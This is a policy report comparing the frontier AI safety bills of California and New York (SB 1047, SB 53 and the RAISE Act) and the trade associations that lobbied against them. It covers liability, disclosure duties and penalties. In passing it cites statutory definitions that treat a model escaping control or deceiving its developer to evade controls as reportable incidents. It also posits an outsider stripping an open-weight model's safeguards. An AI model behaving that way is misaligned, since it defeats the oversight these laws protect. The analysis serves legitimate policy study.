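# Trade associations and the frontier AI safety bills of California and New York

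## The three bills and the associations that lobbied on them

Between 2024 and 2026, California and New York considered three bills to regulate frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that take very large amounts of computing power to train (in these bills, usually more than 10^26 operations). California's governor vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December, on the condition that the legislature rewrite it. All three bills dealt with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

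Trade associations, which member companies fund to lobby on their behalf, opposed all three bills. Their opposition to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is usually thought to have been weaker than their opposition to SB 1047. The two later bills rely mainly on disclosure duties, meaning duties to publish or report something, with a penalty for failing to do so. SB 1047 also imposed liability for harm that a model caused or threatened. Was the opposition to the later bills really weaker, and if so, was it because of this difference or something else?

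### The course of each bill

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) recounts that the first version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that the models lacked hazardous capabilities. Technology groups argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and several federal politicians from California, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, made the same argument. The legislature still passed the bill with broad support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of researchers to advise on what should come next.

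Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. Newsom's researchers published their final report in June, and Wiener revised the bill to match the report more closely. The Assembly passed the new version 59–7 on 12 September, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It took effect in January 2026. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California a bill's "sponsor" is often an outside organisation that proposes the bill and works with its author to get it passed, whereas in New York the sponsor is the legislator who introduces it.

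The RAISE Act's legislative sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The Senate version dates from 27 March 2025 and passed on 12 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* describes the Senate vote as near-unanimous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), Gounardes introduced a bill with the agreed changes on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

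### The associations

TechNet is a national network of technology executives. It has announced OpenAI and Anthropic as members, and senior lawyers from Google and Amazon sit on its council. It usually lobbies in state capitals. TechNet says in *Benefits of Membership* that it worked on 775 state bills in 2024 and had an 87 percent success rate, by its own definition of success. It also runs political action committees, which raise money for candidates. TechNet's *Our Story* lists an office in Sacramento but none in New York State.

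The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was founded in 1972 and is based in Washington, with offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It litigates as readily as it lobbies, often on free-speech grounds, and has a separate centre for state policy. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists Google, Amazon and Apple as board members.

Chamber of Progress is younger and smaller. Adam Kovacevich founded it in 2020, and Wikipedia's *Chamber of Progress* names Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple among its funders. A press report that the copyright blogger Currier quotes adds the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group calls itself center-left, which gives it a hearing with the Democrats who run both states. It says in National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* that its corporate partners have neither a vote on its positions nor a veto over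 them. That may well be true, but the partners still fund the group.

The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every size and sector, and AI is a small part of what it does. It is hard to establish which AI developers fund it. DeSmog's *US Chamber of Commerce* cites a 2015 analysis by Gretchen Goldman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who noted that the membership list was not public. The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is a separate legal entity despite the name, so a letter from one chamber does not state the other's position. CalChamber represents employers across the state's economy in Sacramento, so its arguments on an AI bill tend to be about penalties, employment law and compliance costs as much as about AI.

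Silicon Valley Leadership Group is a regional association that David Packard, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, set up in 1977. Most of its members are technology companies, but banks, hospitals and universities also belong. It charges dues in four tiers based on global revenue, regional presence and company size (*About Us*). *Board Leadership* lists board members from Google, Meta, IBM and Adobe, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. The group's foundation announced an AI policy institute meant to become the technology economy's "unified voice" on AI in Sacramento (*Institute for California AI Policy*). The group later told members that it had spent 2025 blocking measures that threatened innovation, without naming any of them (*2025 Select Member Snapshot*, 2026). SB 53, which the group opposed, became law that year.

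Five other groups come up less often:

- NetChoice represents online businesses, including Meta, YouTube and Etsy, by its description in CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress' *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023).
- SIIA, the Software & Information Industry Association, represents software and information companies.
- BSA, also called The Software Alliance, represents makers of business software.
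- CTA, the Consumer Technology Association, represents the consumer electronics industry.
- Tech:NYC represents technology companies in New York City.

These memberships overlap heavily. Google belongs to TechNet, CCIA and Silicon Valley Leadership Group and helps to fund Chamber of Progress, and its subsidiary YouTube belongs to NetChoice. Five associations that sign a letter can therefore represent largely the same companies, so the number of opposing organisations is a poor measure of how many firms objected.

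### How an association takes a position and records it

Associations differ in how much say they give their members. TechNet lobbies for what it calls "member-endorsed positions". Silicon Valley Leadership Group has used a working group on responsible AI and planned a steering committee for its institute. Chamber of Progress says it gives its corporate partners no vote and keeps to its stated principles even when those partners disagree. Associations' internal discussions are private, so outsiders can read the final letter but can't see which company asked for which paragraph or which companies would have preferred no letter.

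Companies often stay in an association whose position they dislike. Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (2024) quotes a former sustainability chief at a technology company, who said that the usefulness of "the chamber" on cyber security, data privacy and tax outweighed the disagreement over climate. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability called this reasoning a cop-out, because associations are funded by corporate fees and companies could tell them to stop. SB 53 produced the same kind of split. Anthropic, a TechNet member, wrote to the legislature in support of the bill while TechNet was on record against it.

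In California, that record is the list at the end of a committee's bill analysis, where staff print the names of organisations that sent in letters under headings such as "Support", "Oppose" and "Oppose unless amended". "Oppose" means that the group wants the bill to fail. "Oppose unless amended" means that the group will oppose the bill until its author makes named changes, so the letter also lists the changes the group wants. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, CTA and a "Business Software Association", presumably BSA, under "Oppose". It lists CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet under "Oppose unless amended". The US Chamber of Commerce is under neither heading.

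CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had sent the committee a coalition letter, a single letter signed by several organisations and usually drafted by a lead group. They thanked Wiener for his recent amendments, set out their remaining objections, and referred back to points from a letter of 12 July. Associations normally write again as a bill's text changes, so readers can compare the letters to see which objections no longer appear.

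The staff warned in the same analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before. The labels also don't show how hard a group is lobbying. An association can get a label by sending one letter, whether it then sends a lobbyist to every office in the building or does nothing more.

Associations can also send a witness to testify at a committee hearing, where legislators can ask questions. Testimony puts arguments on the public record that might otherwise stay in private meetings. The last instrument is the veto request, a letter asking the governor to reject a bill that the legislature has passed or is about to pass. A group may send one even if it never opposed the bill outright in committee. The September list for SB 53 gave CCIA's position as only "oppose unless amended," yet Lima-Strong reports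 that CCIA joined Chamber of Progress in calling on Newsom to veto the bill.

### Where a lobbyist can change the text

In California, most chances to change a bill come before the final vote. The author can amend the bill on the way to a committee, the committee can make amendments a condition of passing it, and the appropriations committee of each house can then require further amendments. Those committees put bills that would cost the state money on a "suspense file" and decide later which may go forward and in what form. SB 53 went through the suspense file twice and came out with amendments both times. LegiScan shows seven amended versions of the bill between February and September 2025, the last on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted.

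Late amendments can change a bill substantially. The Assembly privacy committee approved SB 53 in July with no votes against. By its second hearing, in September, the bill no longer required independent audits, and the maximum penalty had dropped from $10 million to $1 million. Committee staff wrote that these and other changes were made "to address opposition concerns".

Once the legislature has passed such a bill, California's governor can sign or veto it but cannot edit it, so any influence over the wording has to come earlier and informally. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". A lobbyist who has lost in both houses can only ask the governor to veto the whole bill, and on SB 53 there were 16 days to do so.

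In New York, interested groups can influence a bill both before and after it is introduced. Before he introduced the RAISE Act, Bores gave early drafts to the AI companies that it would affect. He said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that some of them engaged in real detail, while venture capital groups in California declined to and then spent money on killing the bill. After introduction, legislators amend a bill by sending a new print back to committee, which the Senate did on 3 and 9 June. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment before passage removed a requirement to hire third-party auditors.

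The larger opportunity for lobbying comes after both houses have voted. New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators promptly pass a second one that changes it. The changes are called chapter amendments, because a signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of the year's laws and the second bill amends that chapter. Hochul has often set such conditions. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), she required changes to the RAISE Act that kept it from going substantively further than SB 53. Associations could lobby her over individual clauses for the more than six months between the legislature's vote and her signature.

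In California, an association that requests a veto is therefore asking for the only outcome still available. In New York, the request can be a starting point for negotiation, because the governor may settle on a rewrite instead. Not all of the rewriting favours industry. MultiState points out that the final RAISE Act requires large developers to file statements with the state and help fund the office that regulates them, and that neither the earlier versions nor the California law included the payments.

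"The RAISE Act" refers to more than one text. The legislature passed one version in June 2025, and the associations attacked that version in most of their letters. The version that will bind companies from January 2027 includes the chapter amendments.

### Less effort or less effect

Weaker opposition can mean that the associations did less, such as sending fewer letters, using softer labels, spending less money or sending no witness to the hearing. It can also mean that they achieved less by winning fewer amendments, changing fewer votes or obtaining fewer vetoes. Their effort and results often don't match. Against SB 1047, the associations lost in the legislature but got the veto they wanted. On SB 53, they saw the bill narrowed several times but failed to get a veto. Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying as intense as that on the RAISE Act since his social media bill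 two years earlier, yet the act still became law in a reduced form.

Another difficulty is that successful lobbying can reduce later lobbying. An association that has won most of its amendments has less to fight about, and its next letter will be more polite. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were fairly gracious about SB 53 in September 2025. They may have cared less about a disclosure bill from the start, or they may have been gracious because the audits were gone and the largest fine was a tenth of what it had been.

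## What each bill would have made developers answer for

Commentators usually say that SB 1047 imposed liability and SB 53 replaced it with transparency, which is broadly right, although SB 1047 also contained many disclosure duties. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, lists developer liability for catastrophic harms among SB 1047's features, alongside compulsory audits and a shutdown mechanism. New York's RAISE Act fits the contrast less neatly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 offered no damages for harm, but it banned developers from releasing dangerous models and set fines of up to $30 million.

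The table below compares four texts: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor; the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as Newsom signed it; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as both houses passed it that June; and the New York State Senate's chapter amendment (2026), which repealed and replaced the June text.

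| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100m of computing; some costly modified versions | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and over $100m of computing; some smaller models derived from them | Same as SB 53 |
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains a covered model | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500m in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100m on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
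| Harm addressed | Mass casualties or at least $500m of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn of damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Care owed | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
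| Deployment ban | Yes | No | Yes | No, but the developer must file a statement with the state |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on cloud operators | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Published documents | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety protocol | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
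| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | None | None |
| Who may sue | Attorney general; employees, for court orders | Attorney general, for penalties; employees, over retaliation | Attorney general | Attorney general |
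| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if there is harm or imminent risk; damages on top | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m; $1,000 a day for failing to file |

### Which developers the bills cover

All four texts set the same threshold for computing power, 10^26 operations. Under SB 1047 and RAISE as passed, that computing power also had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. Both bills also covered some models that companies built from a covered one. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) itself counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. RAISE as passed had a similar rule, with a $5 million threshold, for distillation, in which a company uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one.

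SB 53 and RAISE as enacted use a revenue test instead of a cost test. Most of their duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Suppose a start-up has spent $150 million on training a model but has sold very little. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed would have given it the full set of duties. Under SB 53 it has to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can't seek a fine if it neglects these duties, because the penalty clauses of SB 53 and RAISE as enacted apply only to large frontier developers.

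The bills also define harm differently. SB 1047 has the lowest damage threshold, at $500 million, and uses the phrase "mass casualties" without giving a number. It also includes other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 instead has a closed list: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

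### Duties to make the model safe

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law and means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Wiener adopted this standard late. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, it replaced "reasonable assurance" in earlier versions of the bill because developers can't foresee every harm. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill.

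A court would have decided whether a developer had been careful enough. The California Legislature listed four things for it to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Because none of the four was conclusive, a developer could have followed its protocol fully and still lost if the protocol was poor.

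SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to write a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to release a model and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer must then follow its framework. According to the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures. A developer that follows a weak framework is therefore in compliance, which arguably gives companies a reason to promise less.

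SB 1047 and RAISE as passed both banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The bans also covered a developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. New York's ban is easy to miss because the legislature put it in a section headed "Transparency requirements". Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has such a ban. A company can still commit in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks that commitment. But the company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

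Three further duties appear only in SB 1047. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the training, the model and every copy or modified version that it controlled. From 2026 it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions where necessary. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved with each new model.

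The last of the three applied to companies that run large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. Penalties started at $50,000 and could reach $10 million for related violations. Amazon and Google therefore had a stake in SB 1047 as cloud providers, regardless of what models they trained themselves.

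### Duties to publish and report

SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish their safety protocols, let the attorney general see the unredacted versions, and submit a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. That statement would have had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's protocol was inadequate. RAISE as passed also required developers to publish a protocol and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but it didn't require them to publish the results.

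SB 53 requires developers to publish more than RAISE did as passed. Large frontier developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results, whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York therefore added disclosure duties as well as removing the deployment ban when it rewrote the RAISE Act along the lines of SB 53.

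Incident reporting is harder to compare because the texts define an incident differently. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed gave developers 72 hours to report near misses, such as the theft of a model's weights, if they increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. Both laws do cover one kind of event before anyone is hurt: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's final text keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to fewer events.

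*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* describes the final RAISE Act as nearly identical to SB 53, though stronger in some areas. Much of the wording is the same. Apart from the shorter deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations, the main difference is administrative. A large frontier developer must file a statement with New York naming its main owners, and it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, and under the act those rules may include new reporting requirements. California gave its agencies much less power. Its Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definition of a frontier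 model.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers, whom neither New York text mentions. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected a wider group, including contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers.

### Who may sue

None of the four texts gives people harmed by a model a right to sue the developer. The two New York versions explicitly rule out a private right of action. SB 53 allows only the attorney general to sue for civil penalties. SB 1047 also gave the attorney general the power to enforce it, but had no clause excluding everyone else.

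The California bills provide for private lawsuits only over employment. Under SB 1047, an employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for an order to stop it. SB 53 lets covered employees sue, and if they win, the court may order the developer to pay their legal fees. If an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. In this respect, SB 53 exposes companies to more private litigation than either version of the RAISE Act.

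California's unfair competition law lets private parties challenge some unlawful business practices even when the statute that was violated doesn't mention private suits. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy (2026)* finds that private parties using this route to enforce AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, could get only an injunction or restitution, not civil penalties. It is uncertain whether a court would allow such a suit over a breach of SB 53. Even if it did, the sums would probably be small, since restitution returns money that the defendant took from the plaintiff and doesn't compensate for other losses.

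### What triggers a penalty, and how large it can be

The four texts differ most in what the attorney general has to show. Under SB 1047, a developer faced a civil penalty only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. This penalty clause was the bill's liability for harm. It set no minimum harm, so the harm could be much smaller than a critical harm. A developer that had met all its duties under the bill owed nothing under it, however severe the harm.

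SB 53 punishes a breach of a disclosure duty whether or not anyone gets hurt. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement about its risks, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. The duty to follow the framework goes beyond disclosure in the narrow sense, since the developer has to do what it said it would. The final RAISE Act penalises the same four failings.

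RAISE as passed falls in between. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation of any of the bill's main duties, which included publishing the safety protocol, putting safeguards in place and obeying the deployment ban, even if no harm had occurred. The fine would have depended on the violation's severity.

As a result, the vetoed bill, SB 1047, was the mildest of the four toward a developer that never published its safety documents but whose model did no damage and posed no imminent threat. It provided for no civil penalty in that case, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to order publication. Calvin presents the lack of a penalty as a concession to critics who worried about premature enforcement. Under SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, a large developer could owe $1 million for the same omission, and under RAISE as passed it could have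 owed $10 million.

SB 1047 capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as the fixed caps in RAISE as passed. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million, so its caps for such models started at roughly these amounts. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, SB 1047's caps would have been $100 million and $300 million, while RAISE's would have stayed the same. SB 53's $1 million cap is 1 percent of the training compute cost for the first model and 0.1 percent for the second.

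Damages under SB 1047 could have cost developers more than the penalties. The attorney general could have sued for monetary damages, which had no cap, and for punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The other three texts mention neither kind. SB 1047 would also have voided any contract that shifted this liability to a model's users and, in some circumstances, let courts hold affiliated companies liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

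### A worked case: an outsider modifies an open-weight model

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify, are a good test of these differences, because the developer loses control of the model once it releases it. Suppose that a company with more than $500 million in revenue spends slightly more than $100 million on computing power to train such a model. An outsider downloads it, spends $1 million on fine-tuning to remove its safeguards, and sets it to attack an electricity grid. The model carries out the attack without further human direction. Nobody dies, but the damage comes to slightly more than $1 billion. (At exactly $1 billion, the property damage would fall just short of the threshold in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act.)

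Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer broke one of its duties, for example by never testing what the model could do with its safeguards removed, or by releasing it despite clear evidence that such an attack was likely. The attorney general would also have had to link the breach to the harm. Calvin explains that if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer wouldn't be responsible. If the attorney general proved both points, the developer would have owed a penalty of up to about $10 million, plus damages that could in principle approach $1 billion. The bill didn't specify whose losses the attorney general could claim for, so a court would have had to decide the amount. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing. It also wouldn't have broken the shutdown rule by failing to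 switch off the outsider's copy, because that rule applied only to copies under its control.

SB 1047's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the outsider's $1 million version, which is not a covered model either. The exclusion looks like a drafting mistake. A defence lawyer would certainly have raised it, but it might not have saved the developer, since the attorney general could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the attack.

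RAISE as passed dealt with outsiders more directly. It attributed harm inflicted by a human being to the developer only if three conditions held: the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the outsider's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or better safety protocols. The second condition would have been hard to meet. Developers know that people strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but an attack that does $1 billion of damage is a possible consequence of a release and not obviously a probable one. For the third, it is unclear whether keeping the weights private counts as a different design. If the attorney general proved all three conditions and showed that the safeguards were inadequate or the release unreasonably risky, the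 developer would have owed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, but no damages under the act.

Under SB 53, the developer owes nothing for the attack itself. It could owe up to $1 million for each of its own violations, such as skipping a test its framework promised to run with the model's safeguards removed. It could owe another $1 million if it learned of the attack and didn't report it within 15 days, assuming that an attack by a modified copy counts as an incident involving the developer's model. It would owe nothing if its framework had said that the company releases weights and can't control what others do with them, and the company had otherwise followed the framework and reported on time.

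The final RAISE Act leads to much the same result, except that the developer has 72 hours to report. If a court treated the skipped test as a first violation and the late report as a subsequent one, the maximum penalty would be $4 million, compared with $2 million in California.

In all four cases, the owners of the grid could also sue the developer under ordinary tort law, which lets people recover losses from those who wrongfully cause them. Each text preserves other legal duties and remedies. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort liability applies unless a law removes it, and that no law does so for software in general. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* is a guide for developers to this exposure, including cases where someone else uses their model to do the damage. A billion-dollar claim was therefore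 possible without SB 1047. The bill would have given a public official the power to bring one, and given courts a written list of precautions against which to measure the developer's conduct.

The legal scholar Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort liability discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and that such liability works badly as the only form of regulation. Disclosure duties partly counter this effect, because a developer that must publish summaries of its risk assessments can't keep all of its findings private. Plaintiffs can also quote those summaries in court, so even a bill that imposes no liability of its own can make an existing claim easier to prove.

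## The associations' case against SB 1047

The associations began writing against SB 1047 in March 2024 and were still doing so in September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk. The text changed a great deal in that time. The legislature acted on several of their objections, but they kept making a few others after the wording they objected to had been removed. Their central complaint was that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. The later laws contain no such liability.

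### The letters and who signed them

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March. CalChamber (2024) followed on 26 March with a coalition letter to the same committee. Eight organisations signed it: CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, the Association of National Advertisers, the Insights Association and the Civil Justice Association of California. The coalition sent a second letter, published by SIIA (2024), to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May. By then, Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the California Land Title Association had joined.

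Opposition had spread well beyond the technology industry by the summer. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 19 organisations as opposed in their analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The list included CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA, but also the Flasher Barricade Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance, neither of which had an obvious stake in frontier models. Only BSA and California Life Sciences took the softer position of "oppose unless amended".

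Most of the remaining letters date from the two weeks around the final votes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) requested a veto on 22 August, before the Assembly had voted. The next day, CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged Assembly members to vote no. The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 on 28 August, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate gave its final approval a day later.

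A separate group had asked for a veto in a joint letter, which R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates to 27 August. The signatories were Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council, Engine, Context Fund and two think tanks, R Street and TechFreedom. They described themselves as coming from across the ideological spectrum. Chamber of Progress announced the letter the next day in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

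The CalChamber coalition, now with 14 signatories, made its own veto request on 6 September. The National Venture Capital Association had joined, as had the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers of commerce, Tech San Diego, the Technology Councils of North America and the California branch of the National Association of Women Business Owners. The manufacturers' association and SIIA were no longer signatories. SIIA still opposed the bill, and had sent Newsom a separate veto request with CTA a week earlier (SIIA and CTA, 2024). Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both the joint letter and the coalition's.

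The coalition also relied on critics from outside the industry. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) pointed to a commentary in *Fortune* by a well-known computer scientist, a letter from the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, and another letter from academics at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The associations could therefore plausibly claim that large technology companies weren't the only ones objecting to the bill.

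### Liability for what outsiders do

The coalition mainly argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a frontier model is a general-purpose tool and its developer can't foresee everything people will do with it, especially after modifying it. In its August and September letters, it gave the example of an outsider who further trains a model on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons data that the original developer had not used. It also compared developers to the makers of a powerful engine. Under a rule like SB 1047's, it wrote, engine makers would have to guarantee that nobody could ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and would be "automatically liable" if someone did, even if the engine had no defect.

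SIIA and CTA made a more technical version of this argument. They said that liability can make developers more careful only if developers can measure the risk, and that no accepted standards existed for measuring how likely people were to misuse a frontier model. Without such standards, a developer's safest course would be not to release adaptable models at all. NetChoice (2024) and the other signatories of the joint letter objected to regulating how companies build models when the state could punish misuse directly. They noted that the legislature was already advancing bills to do that.

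The best evidence for the coalition came from the Assembly committee's staff, who supported the bill. Under the version before them, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. Yet OpenAI had said its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). A leaked and possibly unreliable specification for GPT-4 gave its original training data as 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications.

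Wiener (2024) answered in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had considered and rejected automatic liability for damage. He also argued that developers already faced liability. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, a rule the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill. Anyone harmed by a model could try to sue under that rule, whatever the model's size. SB 1047, by contrast, relied on the attorney general for enforcement and spelled out what careful developers should do.

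In July, Wiener (2024) went further in a letter to two investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, which had made claims similar to the associations'. He wrote that the bill's liability was far narrower than that under existing law because the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. This was too reassuring, because the version then before the Assembly allowed remedies for harm or an imminent threat to public safety, even short of a catastrophe. Private plaintiffs could also have sued the developer over the same event under existing law.

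Another objection to the coalition's argument is that someone who sets out to kill thousands of people is hard to deter with a lawsuit and couldn't pay for the damage. Holding only the wrongdoer liable would leave victims with most of the cost. This is a reason to give developers some duty of care, but it doesn't show how far that duty should extend to copies they no longer control.

### Whether the final text made liability automatic

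SB 1047 as passed did not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on developers. The coalition had compared AI models to car engines. Under the reasonable-care standard that the California Legislature adopted, the developer of a well-designed and properly tested engine would have owed nothing, even if somebody had built a dangerous car around it.

The definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially add to the danger. It also excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. The word "materially" in this last exclusion was added late. The June text had "caused or enabled", which could have covered trivial contributions.

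In the coalition's example of weapons data, the attorney general would therefore have needed to show that the frontier model had made a real difference to the outsider and that its developer had been careless, perhaps by not testing for this kind of modification. The bill would have required developers to explain in their safety protocols how their tests dealt with such modifications.

Anyone whose fine-tuning of a model passed the bill's thresholds would have become the developer of the resulting model and taken on the bill's duties for it. The coalition ignored this when it said that a developer was liable for any harm from "a model built off their original model." But the original developer's protocol would still have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model that could do critical harm. If the developer had ignored an obvious danger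 of this kind, a court could still have asked whether it had taken reasonable care.

The August amendments made matters easier for those who modify models, but not for the companies whose models they modify. As Calvin explains, nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning could become a developer under the bill, and no agency could change that figure. The original developer was meant to remain responsible for taking reasonable care over these cheaper modifications, which include nearly everything a malicious amateur could afford. (The faulty definition of a covered model derivative might have let it escape, but the coalition didn't raise this in its later letters.)

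The coalition was right that developers would have to consider what strangers might do with their models, but liability would not have been automatic, as it claimed. In September it reasonably asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out that it would contribute to a weapon of mass destruction. Legally it could be, because reasonable care doesn't require eliminating risk and the bill banned only releases that posed an unreasonable risk. But negligence law requires more care when the potential harm is greater. No court had applied the standard to a frontier model, and a cautious general counsel might well have advised against releasing the weights of a very capable one.

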